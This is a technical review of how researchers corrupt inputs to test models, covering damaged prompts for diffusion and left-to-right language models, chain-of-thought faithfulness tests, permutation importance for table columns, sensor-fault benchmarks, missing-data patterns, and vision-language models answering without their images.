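Most language models write from left to right, and each token can depend only on the tokens before it. A diffusion language model starts with an answer made entirely of mask tokens and fills them in over many steps, using the text on both sides. This might help with damaged prompts, because later words can clarify an earlier misspelling. But the prompt stays fixed, so the model never corrects the errors in it.

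Yadav and colleagues compared two diffusion models with left-to-right models of similar size. They used nine alterations, each at three or four rates, for a total of 32 conditions. Each condition included 200 questions from each of three tests. The table shows the results for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The relative loss is the fall in accuracy divided by the clean accuracy, averaged over the conditions.

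| Model | Type | Clean | Damaged | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | Diffusion | 62.5% | 43.4% | 30.6% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Left-to-right | 46.0% | 24.5% | 47.0% |
| Dream-7B | Diffusion | 19.0% | 12.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Left-to-right | 82.5% | 56.8% | 31.5% |

LLaDA had a smaller relative loss than LLaMA-3 on all three tests, but Dream's loss was not smaller than Qwen2.5's on any of them. Yadav and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on how developers trained each model and doesn't follow from the diffusion method. These results refute the claim that diffusion always helps, but two pairs of models are too few to estimate its average effect.

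The relative loss can also make a weak model look better than it is. On trivia questions, LLaDA lost 32% of its accuracy and LLaMA-3 lost 41%, but LLaMA-3 still answered 32.3% of the corrupted questions correctly, compared with 12.8% for LLaDA.

LLaMA-3's clean score on GSM8K is suspiciously low. Labiosa and colleagues measured 78.4% for the same model and test, 32 points higher. The prompt, the limit on answer length or the software that extracts the answer might explain the gap. Any of these could also change how much the noise appears to lower the score, so the 47% loss may not be typical of the model.

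### A probe for damaged tokens

Yadav and colleagues also tested whether damaged tokens can be identified from a model's activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to label each token as damaged or clean. They took activations from 17 layers, trained the probe on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. At the best layer, its accuracy was between 94% and 99% for every model and condition they probed, compared with 50% for guessing.

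They infer that the models represent the damage but fail to deal with it when answering. They present this as established in the abstract, but call the probe correlational in the body of the paper. A misspelling leaves unusual fragments, such as "doct" and "p", which a classifier might recognise without the network's later processing. Testing the probe on rare but correctly spelled names, which also split into fragments, would show how much of its accuracy comes from the fragments alone. Even if the activations show that "doctpr" is wrong, they may not contain the intended word.

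As a further test, the researchers masked suspicious tokens in the prompt and had the diffusion model fill them in before answering. None of the five versions reliably improved accuracy, which they see as more evidence that the fault lies in producing the answer. But a perfect repair would restore the clean prompt, and so the original accuracy, which means the result shows only that these repairs were poor. In one version, a spell-checker flagged valid names and mathematical variables, which the model then replaced with invented words.

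### Following the damage through the layers

Labiosa and colleagues measured how far damage changes the activations at each layer. *Syntactic Perturbations Reveal Representational Correlates of Hierarchical Phrase Structure* (2021) had earlier compared altered sentences layer by layer to study how models represent grammar. For layer L, the divergence is

LRD(L) = 1 − cos( h_clean, h_damaged )

where h is the layer's activations averaged over all tokens, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers. The divergence is 0 when both lists point in the same direction.

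The divergence followed two patterns across five models. In Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B, it was large in the early layers and had fallen by between 21% and 60% from its initial level by the last layer. In Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B, it started small and grew with depth.

A larger divergence did not mean more errors. With three other kinds of typing error, the divergence at the last layer was 0.066–0.105 in Llama-3 and 0.016–0.023 in Phi-3.5. Yet Llama-3 kept 87–90% of its originally correct answers, and Phi-3.5 only 60–72%.

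### Restoring clean activations

To find the layers where damage causes a wrong answer, Labiosa and colleagues used activation patching on questions that a model answered correctly only when the prompt was clean:

1. Run the clean prompt and store the activations.
2. Run the damaged prompt, but replace the activations at one layer with the stored ones.
3. Let the network continue from there and check whether the answer is correct again.
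4. Repeat this for every layer.

They restored all layers at once to set an upper bound and inserted random noise to set a lower bound. They treated a model's results as reliable only if restoring all layers corrected at least 80% of the failures. Of the five models, only Phi-3.5 and Llama-3 met this requirement. Restoring a layer helped most at layers 1 to 8 in Phi-3.5 and at layer 1 in Llama-3.

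Restoration generally helped more in layers where the divergence was smaller, with a rank correlation of −0.88 in Phi-3.5 and −0.72 in Llama-3. But neighbouring layers behave so similarly that each correlation is based on the equivalent of only three to five independent observations. Even with five, the two measures would rank the observations in exactly opposite order by chance once in 120 times, so the reported p-values, which are below 0.001, look too small. The Phi-3.5 result is also puzzling, because Labiosa and colleagues describe its divergence as large in the early layers, where restoration helped most. That would fit a negative correlation only if the early peak were very narrow.

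Restoring clean activations probably won't help most at the layer where the clean and damaged activations differ most, because damage enters at the bottom of the network and can grow as later layers process it. The difference may be largest at layer 30 even though the error began at layer 1. Restoring clean activations at layer 1 corrects the input to every later layer, whereas restoring them at layer 30 leaves in place what the first 29 layers computed from the damaged prompt, and the model still draws on those computations for each new token of a long answer.

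The size of the divergence is also a poor guide because later layers don't use every part of the activations equally. Suppose a layer's activations are the two numbers (10, 1), and the model answers "yes" whenever the second number is positive. Changing the activations to (2, 1) gives a divergence of about 0.07 without changing the answer, while changing them to (10, −1) flips the answer with a divergence of only 0.02.

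Chan and colleagues found a similar mismatch among GPT-2's attention heads. They replaced 30% of the tokens at random, measured how much more widely each head spread its attention, and then restored the clean output of one head at a time. Induction heads help a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, and copying heads raise the probability of the tokens they attend to. The table shows how strongly each behaviour correlated with the two measures.

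| Behaviour of the head | Correlation with change in attention | Correlation with recovery after restoring |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | 0.57 | −0.15 |
| Copying | 0.13 | 0.74 |

The heads whose attention changed most were therefore not the ones worth restoring. Chan and colleagues warn that these correlations don't prove that copying causes the recovery. They patched only prompts with replaced or shuffled tokens, because typing errors change the number of tokens, so the tenth position, for example, may hold different words in the clean and damaged runs. Labiosa and colleagues patched prompts with typing errors, so mismatched positions might be one reason three of their models missed the 80% requirement.

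Labiosa and colleagues also tested where in a model to correct for damaged prompts, by training small add-ons called adapters on groups of neighbouring layers. Adapters in the middle layers often made accuracy on damaged prompts worse, by as much as 7.8 points in Qwen2.5-7B, while those in the deepest layers had almost no effect or helped slightly. An early adapter also changes how every later layer processes clean prompts, which probably explains much of the harm. They conclude that the layers their diagnostics identify are the worst places for a repair. Their results for Phi-3.5 fit this conclusion poorly, because adapters on layers 0 to 9, where patching worked best, lowered accuracy by about 1 point, while those on layers 10 to 14 lowered it by 5.3.

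### Truncating and corrupting written reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and these steps may help them handle a damaged prompt. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) proposes that a model first rewrites the problem without the noise and then solves the clean version. Testers can also damage the steps themselves to find out whether the answer depends on them.

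Suppose the question is how many pencils remain when a teacher has three boxes of 12 and gives away 8. The model writes "3 × 12 = 36. 36 − 8 = 28." and answers 28. There are three common tests:

- Truncation keeps only "3 × 12 = 36" and requires an immediate answer.
- An inserted error changes the first step to "3 × 12 = 38" and lets the model continue. If the model follows the text, it answers 30.
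- Filler replaces all the reasoning with "...".

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) used all three. Truncation and inserted errors gave broadly similar results. The answers depended on the reasoning considerably more in some tasks than in others, and this dependence was not strongly related to how much the reasoning improved accuracy. It was clearly strongest on AQuA (algebra problems) and LogiQA (logic questions). Lanham and colleagues suggest that their models had limited ability to solve these without written steps.

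Later papers compute scores from these tests. *CASE* (2026) replaces the reasoning with filler on 500 questions and reports the share of answers that change. It also truncates the reasoning, supplying the first sentence, then the first two, and so on, to find how early the model can give its final answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a single "..." as filler because earlier work had found that repeated filler gives less reliable measurements. It counts reasoning as unfaithful on this measure if the answer stays the same.

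Scoring details can affect the result. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026), which measures a model's predictions with some steps left out, ignores fixed labels such as "Step 1" because any model can predict them. It also rechecks by hand every answer that the software marked wrong, because the software sometimes rejected correct ones.

Truncation can also happen by accident. Labiosa and colleagues first limited answers to 100 tokens, which cut off some of the reasoning, and their software scored the truncated answers as empty. Under this limit, one adapter appeared to raise accuracy by 7.3 points, but when the limit was 512 tokens, it lowered accuracy by 3.5 points.

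### When the answer stays the same

If the model still answers 28 after the tester replaces its reasoning with filler, it may be able to solve the problem without written steps. The unchanged answer doesn't show that the model ignored the steps when it had them. As with "great" and "superb", the written steps and the model's unwritten computation may each be enough on their own.

An inserted error can also leave the answer unchanged because the model corrects it. A model that reads "3 × 12 = 38" may change the result to 36 and continue, which requires using the text. Truncation has no effect if the remaining text already contains the answer, as often happens when a model solves a problem and then checks its work. On multiple-choice questions, a model whose reasoning has been removed may also guess the same option again.

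A changed answer is ambiguous too. Reasoning that consists of three dots is off-distribution for most models, so the answer may change because the input is unusual. The tester also has to compare the number of changed answers with the noise floor. A useful control for an inserted error is to reword the same step without changing its meaning.

Inserting an error into a model's reasoning is most informative when the model then gives the specific wrong answer that the error implies. Suppose a model answers 450 of 500 problems correctly with reasoning, and 300 of those 450 correctly without it. Replacing the reasoning with filler should change about 150 answers, but the tester learns little from the 300 that stay correct about whether the model used its reasoning. The tester then inserts an error into the reasoning for those 300 problems. If 60 answers change to exactly the number that the error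 implies, such as 30 pencils instead of 28, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the model used the written steps on those problems even though it could have solved them without any. The test doesn't settle the other 240, because the model may have corrected the error or never relied on that step.

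## Corrupting table columns and sensor channels

A tester can remove one patient's blood pressure from a table by replacing it with another patient's, since every row has the same columns. The replacement is a realistic value, unlike a black square or a mask token, but it may not fit the rest of the row.

Permutation importance does this to a whole column. Breiman introduced it in *Random Forests* (2001) for groups of decision trees, but it works with any model:

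1. Measure the model's error on a set of rows, preferably from outside its training data.
2. Shuffle the values of one column among the rows and leave the other columns alone.
3. Run the same model again, without retraining it, and record how much the error rises.
4. Restore the column and repeat with the next one.

In Breiman's test on a diabetes dataset, shuffling variable 2 raised the error most, followed by variables 8 and 6. A forest trained on variable 2 alone had an error rate of 29.7%. Adding variable 8 reduced this only to 29.4%, while adding variable 6 reduced it to 26.4%. Breiman attributes this to variable 8 carrying some of the same information as variable 2. The full forest relied on variable 8, even though adding it to variable 2 barely reduced the error.

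### The formula for a linear model

For a linear model, the size of the rise follows from a short calculation. Suppose the model is

f(x) = a + b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2 + …

and least squares chose the coefficients, so that they minimise the average squared error. Let e = y − f(x) be the error on one row. Shuffling column j replaces x_j with x_j′, a value from a random row. The new error is e + b_j (x_j − x_j′), and its square is

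e² + 2 e b_j (x_j − x_j′) + b_j² (x_j − x_j′)²

The first term is the original squared error. The second averages to zero, because least squares leaves errors that are uncorrelated with x_j, and x_j′ comes from an unrelated row. In the third, the squared difference between two independent draws from one column averages twice the column's variance. Shuffling therefore raises the expected squared error by

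2 b_j² Var(x_j)

*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives a proof. (This Hooker is the statistician Giles Hooker, not the first author of the ROAR study.) Replacing the column with its mean would raise the error by half as much as permuting it, because the model loses the true value but doesn't receive a wrong one.

### Two thermometers

Suppose x_1 and x_2 are readings from two thermometers in the same room, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.95, and the model gives each a coefficient of 1. Shuffling x_1 without regard to x_2 raises the squared error by 2 × 1² × 1 = 2.0.

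The tester could instead draw a new x_1 from its distribution given x_2. The variance of x_1 given x_2 is 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975, so this conditional resampling raises the error by only 2 × 0.0975 = 0.195.

Free shuffling measures how much the fitted model uses x_1, while conditional resampling measures how much x_1 adds beyond x_2. For a model that uses only the first thermometer, with coefficients of 1 and 0, free shuffling scores the columns 2.0 and 0. Conditional resampling scores them 0.195 and 0, so the only column the model uses appears to matter little.

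Neither method shows what the two thermometers contribute together. If the tester shuffles both columns but keeps each pair of readings intact, the original model's error rises by 2 × Var(x_1 + x_2) = 2 × 3.9 = 7.8. The separate scores add up to only 4.0 with free shuffling and 0.39 with conditional resampling. Hooker and Mentch recommend removing or shuffling pairs of columns together, then retraining the model.

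Free shuffling can also understate a signal that the model spreads over many columns. If five identical columns each have a coefficient of 0.2, each scores 2 × 0.2² = 0.08, whereas a single column with a coefficient of 1 would score 2.0. *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (2013) derives a more general version, in which each column's importance shrinks faster as more correlated columns share the signal.

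### Pregnant men

Hooker and Mentch object mainly that free shuffling creates rows unlike any in the training data, an argument they developed further in a later version with Zhou. In a table that records sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men. The model then has to extrapolate to combinations it has no data about. In the two-thermometer example, the readings differ by more than 1 in about 0.16% of real rows but in 48% of shuffled ones.

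They tested the effect on simulated data with ten columns and known coefficients. Columns 1 to 5 had a coefficient of 1, and column 9 had 1.2. When the columns were independent, linear models, random forests and small neural networks all ranked them correctly. When columns 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.9, the forests and neural networks ranked both above columns 3 to 5, and often above column 9. The linear models still ranked the columns correctly.

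A second simulation shows why shuffling a forest's inputs can make an irrelevant one look important. Only x_1 affected the outcome, but x_2 was strongly correlated with x_1. Almost no training rows had a high x_1 and a low x_2, so each tree's predictions there averaged rows from one end of the data or the other. The forest's predictions in that region therefore changed with x_2, which made x_2 look important when it was shuffled. The neural networks had a different problem. Their predictions in the nearly empty regions varied widely between training runs.

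Hooker and Mentch suggest conditional resampling, or retraining the model after dropping or shuffling a column. These methods gave similar rankings in their simulation. In hourly bicycle rental data, temperature looked important under ordinary permutation importance but quite unimportant after shuffling and retraining. As with ROAR, a result from a retrained model doesn't show that the original model ignored temperature.

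In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026), Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues also call free shuffling flawed. Their alternatives include knockoffs, artificial columns that imitate the correlations in the table without adding information about the outcome.

Free shuffling still has advantages. It tests the model that people will use and needs no second model, whereas conditional resampling requires a model of each column given the others, and errors in that model affect the score. Unusual combinations also occur in practice. If one of two thermometers breaks, their readings will no longer match, and free shuffling gives some idea of what the model will then do. The objection to free shuffling is strongest when some combinations of values are impossible, as with sex and pregnancy, or when the aim is to learn about the world rather than the model.

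### The total Sobol index

Engineers who study simulations use a related score, the total Sobol index. For column j it is

S_j = E[ Var( f(X) given all columns except x_j ) ] / Var( f(X) )

The total index of a column x_j is the variance of the output when x_j varies and the row's other columns stay fixed, averaged over rows and divided by the output's total variance. *Factor Importance Ranking and Selection using Total Indices* (2024) contrasts it with the first-order index, which covers only the effect a column has by itself, without its interactions with other columns.

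If the columns are independent, drawing x_j from another row is the same as letting it vary while the others stay fixed. Permutation importance for squared error is then

2 × Var( f(X) ) × S_j

provided that the model's errors are unrelated to the changes in its output, as they are when the model has learned the true average outcome for each input.

If f = x_1 + x_2 + x_1 x_2, where x_1 and x_2 are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, each of the three terms contributes 1 to the output's variance of 3. The first-order index of x_1 is 1/3, and its total index is 2/3 because it includes the interaction. Shuffling x_1 raises the squared error by 2 × 3 × 2/3 = 4.

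The link fails for correlated columns. Each of the two thermometers has a first-order index of 97.5% and a total index of 2.5%. Either reading alone explains nearly all of the output's variance, so the other adds little.

*MDA for random forests* (2021) treats the total index as the right quantity to estimate when looking for a small group of predictive columns, and offers a version of permutation importance that estimates it even when columns are correlated. But *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) argues that the index substantially underestimates the importance of columns that are highly correlated with others. When using the index to choose columns, it is safer to drop one at a time and recalculate, because a tester who dropped every column below 5% at once would discard both thermometers.

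### Noise, mean filling and stuck sensors

Robustness tests corrupt columns to measure how well a model performs on faulty data. For the linear model, the earlier calculation also gives the harm from several common faults. The last column applies the formulas to the first thermometer.

| Damage to x_j | Rise in expected squared error | Thermometer |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | 2 b_j² Var(x_j) | 2.0 |
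| Filling with the mean | b_j² Var(x_j) | 1.0 |
| Adding independent noise of variance v | b_j² v | 1.0 if v = 1 |
| Sticking at a distance c from the mean | b_j² (Var(x_j) + c²) | 10.0 if c = 3 |
| Filling with the best prediction from the other columns | b_j² Var(x_j given the others) | 0.0975 |

A sensor stuck at an extreme value raises the error ten times as much here as one whose reading is replaced with its mean. If both thermometers fail and the tester replaces both readings with their means, the error rises by 3.9, nearly four times the rise from losing one. Testing one sensor at a time therefore understates the harm when a shared cause, such as a power cut, disables several at once. *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (2026) includes the loss of a whole group of related sensors among its six failure patterns.

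*Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) tested models that estimate a quantity from sensors that measure other things, such as heart rate from a wristband. The tests covered nine datasets and ten kinds of fault, including noise, drift and stuck readings, with one channel damaged at a time at 20 severities. The main robustness score is a model's average error under faults divided by its error on clean data. This ratio averaged 1.281 across the datasets for XGBoost, the tree-based method from the MCal tests, and 2.112 for ModernTCN, a convolutional network.

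ModernTCN also had the lowest clean error on most of the datasets, so the ratio alone is a poor basis for choosing a model. The table shows the root-mean-square error on two of the datasets.

| | XGBoost | ModernTCN |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate, clean | 9.51 | 2.41 |
| Heart rate, with faults | 12.38 | 5.27 |
| Ratio | 1.30 | 2.19 |
| Tyre temperature, clean | 3.74 | 2.36 |
| Tyre temperature, with faults | 4.44 | 11.39 |
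| Ratio | 1.19 | 4.84 |

On heart rate, ModernTCN has the worse ratio but less than half XGBoost's error under faults. On tyre temperature, its average error under faults is higher than the error from always predicting the training mean. Brandt and colleagues trained each model with a single random seed, so small differences between models may not be reliable.

The same study also tested sensor dropout, which sets random channels to their mean during training so that the model learns to work without them. Replacing one channel with its mean raised a plain transformer's error to 1.718 times its clean value. With sensor dropout, the ratio was 1.034.

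Dropout raised the error on clean inputs by about 27% on average. For heart rate, it raised the clean error from 6.89 to 12.05 and lowered the error with a missing channel only from 15.12 to 13.21. If these errors are averaged over time, dropout lowers the average only when a channel is missing more than about 73% of the time. This benefit also requires someone to detect the fault and fill in the mean. Without that step, the transformer with dropout had about 10% more error than the plain one over all ten faults.

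In forecasting, the most harmful fault depends on what the model has to predict. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) applied eight faults to four datasets. Noise and other distorted values generally did the most harm on the two datasets with a single quantity to predict, while stuck sensors and missing data did more harm on the two where the model had to forecast every channel. They also tested one of the every-channel datasets, readings from an electricity transformer, with only the oil temperature to predict. With the same inputs, faults and 96-hour forecast length, the most harmful kind of fault changed from lost data to distorted values for all seven forecasting methods.

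Their ratio uses mean squared error, so a model whose root-mean-square error doubles would score 4 in their benchmark and 2 in the one by Brandt and colleagues.

For ordinary tables, *TabFSBench* (2025) found that models lost more performance as more columns shifted or disappeared, and that no model was consistently best. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) uses the same benchmark to test a transformer for tables. Both papers divide the change in a score by the score on clean data.

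### Scattered readings and continuous gaps

Suppose a sensor records temperatures of 10, 14, 17, 18, 17, 14 and 10 degrees over a day. If the 18 is missing, drawing a straight line between its neighbours gives 17, which is off by 1. If the middle five readings are missing, the line gives 10 for all of them and is off by as much as 8. Five missing readings scattered over several days would probably do much less harm than five in a row. If the sensor fails permanently, there is no later reading to draw a line to.

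*TSI-Bench* (2024) compared methods for filling in time series with half of the values missing. Errors were generally higher when the missing values formed continuous runs. In *Are Time-Indexed Foundation Models the Future of Time Series Imputation?* (2025), joining the remaining readings with straight lines was still highly competitive when 50–70% of the readings were missing at scattered points, but it did much worse with a few day-long gaps.

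Scattered losses may be harder than one long gap for a model that groups readings into patches. The forecasting model in *t₀* (2026) uses patches of 32 time steps, fills missing values with zero and flags them. If 10% of the readings are missing at random, only about 3% of its patches are complete (0.9³² ≈ 0.034), whereas a single gap of the same length leaves about 90% complete. The flags may help the model compensate, so testers should try both patterns.

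The pattern also affects which model a developer would choose. In *The Effect of Missingness-Pattern Mismatch on Method Selection for Time-Series Classification*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) removed equal numbers of readings from 64 datasets, either as scattered points or as one block, and filled the gaps with straight lines. They picked the best of three classifiers under one pattern and tested it under each. Picking under a different pattern from the one used in the test lowered accuracy, averaged equally over classes, by 1.14 points overall and by 2.46 points with 30% of the readings missing. Most of the loss came from picking a classifier on blocks and using it on scattered points. The reverse had a small effect that was not statistically significant.

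### Values missing for a reason

Statisticians use Rubin's three categories of missing values. Values are missing completely at random if the chance of losing one doesn't depend on the data, as when a lab drops a sample. They are missing at random if the chance depends only on values that are still in the table, such as the patient's age. They are missing not at random if it depends on the missing value itself or on something else outside the table. *One Pipeline, Many Transformers* (2025) tests ways of filling in tables under 11 patterns of missing values, nine of which are missing not at random.

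These categories describe why values are missing, whether the gaps are scattered points or blocks. For example, a broken sensor can leave a long gap completely at random, and a sensor that fails only in extreme heat can leave scattered gaps that are not random because they depend on the temperature.

For a prediction model, it also matters whether the reason a value is missing is related to the outcome. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients are seriously ill, and doctors order a blood test for 90% of them but only 10% of the rest. Of the 740 patients without a result, 20 (2.7%) are seriously ill. A model can learn from this that a missing result indicates low risk.

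Suppose a tester deletes half of the 260 results at random. That leaves 870 patients with blanks, of whom 110 (12.6%) are seriously ill. The model will underestimate their risk, partly because a blank no longer means what it meant in training. Random deletion is realistic if the hospital's computer sometimes loses results. It is a poor guide to how the model would perform at a hospital whose doctors order fewer tests, since they would probably skip the healthier patients first.

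Missing cases in the training data raise the same issue. *Tabular Foundation Models for Weighted Regression and Classification* (2026) made the training data incomplete in four ways on 156 datasets and kept the evaluation data complete. Its weighted method raised average accuracy by 3.49 points when missingness depended on the outcome alone, and by 5.54 points when it depended on both the outcome and the other columns. When missingness did not depend on the outcome, the method lowered accuracy by at most 0.16 points. A test that only deletes values at random would therefore have missed nearly all of the problem the method corrects.

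## Withholding a whole type of input

A vision-language model may receive a question without its image, for example when a hospital's software fails to attach an X-ray. Testers reproduce this situation by asking a model a benchmark's questions with and without the images. The difference in accuracy is the Visual Gain that Saxena and colleagues compared with the harm from corruption. Unlike pruning most of an image's tokens, withholding the image leaves the model with only the text.

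### Four ways to withhold an image

Silent removal deletes the image but leaves the question unchanged, including phrases such as "in this X-ray". The tester can also tell the model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. A third method substitutes a blank image, usually black, so the model still receives visual tokens but no useful content. The fourth substitutes a real image from another question. Swapping images among questions is permutation importance with the image as the shuffled column, and choosing replacements from the same subject area brings it closer to conditional resampling.

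Removing the image without telling the model tests how many questions it can answer from the text alone and whether it detects that the image is missing. Telling the model about the removal makes the second test trivial. A blank image imitates a failed camera, but it is as unlike the training data as the black squares in earlier tests. A swapped image looks normal, so the model can detect the problem only by comparing the image with the question.

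Results from one method of withholding an image don't carry over to another. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) measured how often models answered as if an unsuitable image supported the question. On 1,000 questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so 73.9% of the time with a black image, 37.5% with a wrong image from the same subject area and 23.7% with one from another area. In a separate experiment, they trained the model to decline when the image was blank. It then always did so, but it still answered 91.6% of questions that came with a wrong image, a failure that testing with blank images alone would have missed.

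The measured failure rate also depends on how the responses are scored. Another AI model usually judges them, and if it is given only the text of a response, it counts an accurate description of the wrong image as a failure. With such a judge, the untrained models in this study had failure rates of 70.0% to 97.9% on the unsuitable images. With a judge that also received captions of the images, the range was 45.0% to 88.2%. Even those rates were probably too high, because people agreed with only about 60% of the failures that the second judge reported.

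### Medical questions without their pictures

In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft Research removed the images from multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, 743 from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and 1,141 from *JAMA*. Each question combines a short case description with one or more images. The table gives percentage accuracy for five of the six models. The sixth, DeepSeek-VL2, scored below 40% throughout.

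| Model | NEJM, with images | NEJM, without | JAMA, with images | JAMA, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.89 | 67.56 | 86.59 | 82.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.95 | 65.01 | 84.84 | 74.93 |
| o3 | 80.89 | 67.03 | 84.75 | 82.65 |
| o4-mini | 75.91 | 66.49 | 80.46 | 78.44 |
| GPT-4o | 66.90 | 37.28 | 69.94 | 68.89 |

GPT-5 lost 13.33 points on NEJM but only 3.68 on JAMA. Clinicians who rated the benchmarks for the study also judged most JAMA questions solvable from the text, so a high JAMA score is weak evidence that a model can interpret medical images.

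GPT-4o lost the most on NEJM and the least on JAMA, so the size of the drop probably doesn't measure how much a model relies on images in general. A second test suggests that GPT-4o's large drop on NEJM came from declining to answer. Gu and colleagues selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. Each had five options, so guessing would score 20%. GPT-5 scored 66.28% with the images and 37.71% without them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 scored about the same as GPT-5 without them. GPT-4o scored 3.4% without them because it often declined to answer.

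Scoring a refusal as a wrong answer makes a cautious model look heavily dependent on images. It also hides how well the model guesses. GPT-4o's score of 3.4% is six correct answers. That would match chance if the model attempted 30 questions, but would be far better than chance if it attempted ten. Testers should report the share of refusals and the accuracy on the questions the model attempts.

GPT-5 answered 66 questions correctly, too many to be luck, since guessing would give about 35, with a standard deviation of about 5. But the clinicians were judging whether a doctor could determine the diagnosis from the text, and a model can beat the 20% expected from guessing with much less information. For example, some of the five diagnoses may be more common than others, or more likely to appear in a journal's picture quiz. Gu and colleagues also note that many of the questions are online, so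 the models may have seen them in training.

### Shuffled options and replaced distractors

Gu and colleagues altered the answer options of the same 175 questions to find out what the models were using. When they shuffled the order of the options, accuracy without images fell from 37.71% to 32.00% for GPT-5, from 37.14% to 33.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 37.71% to 31.42% for o3, but stayed at 33.71% for o4-mini. They attribute the drops to the models relying on the position of the answers.

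The evidence for that is weak. Without the images, GPT-5 answered only ten fewer questions correctly after the shuffle. If 20 answers went from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right, McNemar's statistic would be 100/30, or 3.3, which is below the 3.84 needed for significance. With the images present, GPT-5 answered eight more questions correctly after the shuffle, and Gu and colleagues suggest that this change may be random variation. Random variation could also explain much of the drop without images, and running several different shuffles would show whether it does.

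Replacing the wrong options, called distractors, had a much clearer effect. The replacements came from other questions in the same dataset.

| Distractors replaced | GPT-5, without images | GPT-5, with images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| 1 | 33.1% | 69.7% |
| 2 | 29.2% | 73.7% |
| 3 | 24.3% | 86.3% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 90.9% |

Replacing all four distractors with options from unrelated questions made the task easier when the images were included, because the new distractors had nothing to do with the picture. But GPT-5 no longer did better than guessing when the images were removed, so the useful cue had been in the set of options as a whole. Exam writers who want plausible distractors pick conditions that resemble the right answer, which makes the option that has most in common with the others a good guess.

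This result does not rule out memorisation. Many of the questions contain little more than "What is the diagnosis?", so a model that had memorised the quiz could recognise an item mainly by its options. Replacing the options would remove that cue too.

In another variant, Gu and colleagues replaced one distractor with "Unknown". GPT-5's accuracy without images rose by about 5 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini gained more than 8. Their table shows o3 falling from 37.71% to 34.28%, although they write that every model improved. They infer that models treat "Unknown" as a weak distractor rather than a way to abstain. The size of GPT-5's gain fits this explanation, since a model that never chooses "Unknown" is guessing among four options instead of five, which raises chance accuracy from 20% to 25%. However, the prompt told the models to reply only with an option, which may have discouraged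 them from abstaining.

### Forty images that change the answer

In the last of these tests, Gu and colleagues took 40 NEJM questions and replaced each image with one that matched a distractor. The text and options stayed the same, but the distractor became the right answer. GPT-5 scored 83.33% with the original images and 51.67% with the new ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 80.83% to 47.50%, o3 from 76.67% to 52.50%, and o4-mini from 71.67% to 37.50%. GPT-4o rose from 36.67% to 41.67%.

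Gu and colleagues see the drops as a sign of brittle associations between images and answers. They acknowledge that the new images may be harder to interpret. The original images may also have been in the training data.

The same numbers contain good evidence that the models do use the images. A model that ignored them would give the same answer to both versions of a question, and could be right on only one. Its two accuracies could then add up to at most 100%. GPT-5's add up to 135%, so it must have changed from one right answer to the other on at least 35% of the questions:

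83.33% + 51.67% − 100% = 35%

By the same calculation, the minimum is 28% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 29% for o3 and 9% for o4-mini. For GPT-4o the sum is below 100%, so the result is inconclusive. The sample is small, but the models that scored well above chance without images clearly used images when they had them.

A fuller report would separate two kinds of error on the swapped images. A model that keeps the original answer may be relying on the text, while one that picks a third option has probably misread the new image.

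### Descriptions of images that did not exist

When an image is withheld, testers can check whether the model describes it anyway, as well as whether its answers are accurate. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) call a response a mirage if it describes a non-existent image without any sign of uncertainty. They wrote 200 questions in 20 categories, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", and sent them without images to models including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini-3-Pro reported a specific Texas plate. Asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

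On average, the models responded this way more than 60% of the time. When Asadi and colleagues added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models. The judge, GPT-5, checked only whether a response expressed uncertainty or mentioned a missing image, so it also counted bare answers that described nothing.

They also asked Gemini-3-Pro for a diagnosis 200 times in each of five medical fields, telling the model that one attachment was included although there was none. It diagnosed diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, more often than it reported normal findings. This setup realistically imitates a failed upload, but it also gives the model false information, so the result can't be compared directly with silent removal.

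### How much accuracy remains

Asadi and colleagues then tested four models on six benchmarks with and without images or video frames. They define the mirage score as

accuracy without images / accuracy with images

GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%.

Guessing inflates this ratio. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consisted of yes/no questions about radiology images. A model that scored 70% with the images and guessed at random without them would keep 50/70, or 71%, of its accuracy. Subtracting the 50% expected by chance from both accuracies before dividing would give 0%.

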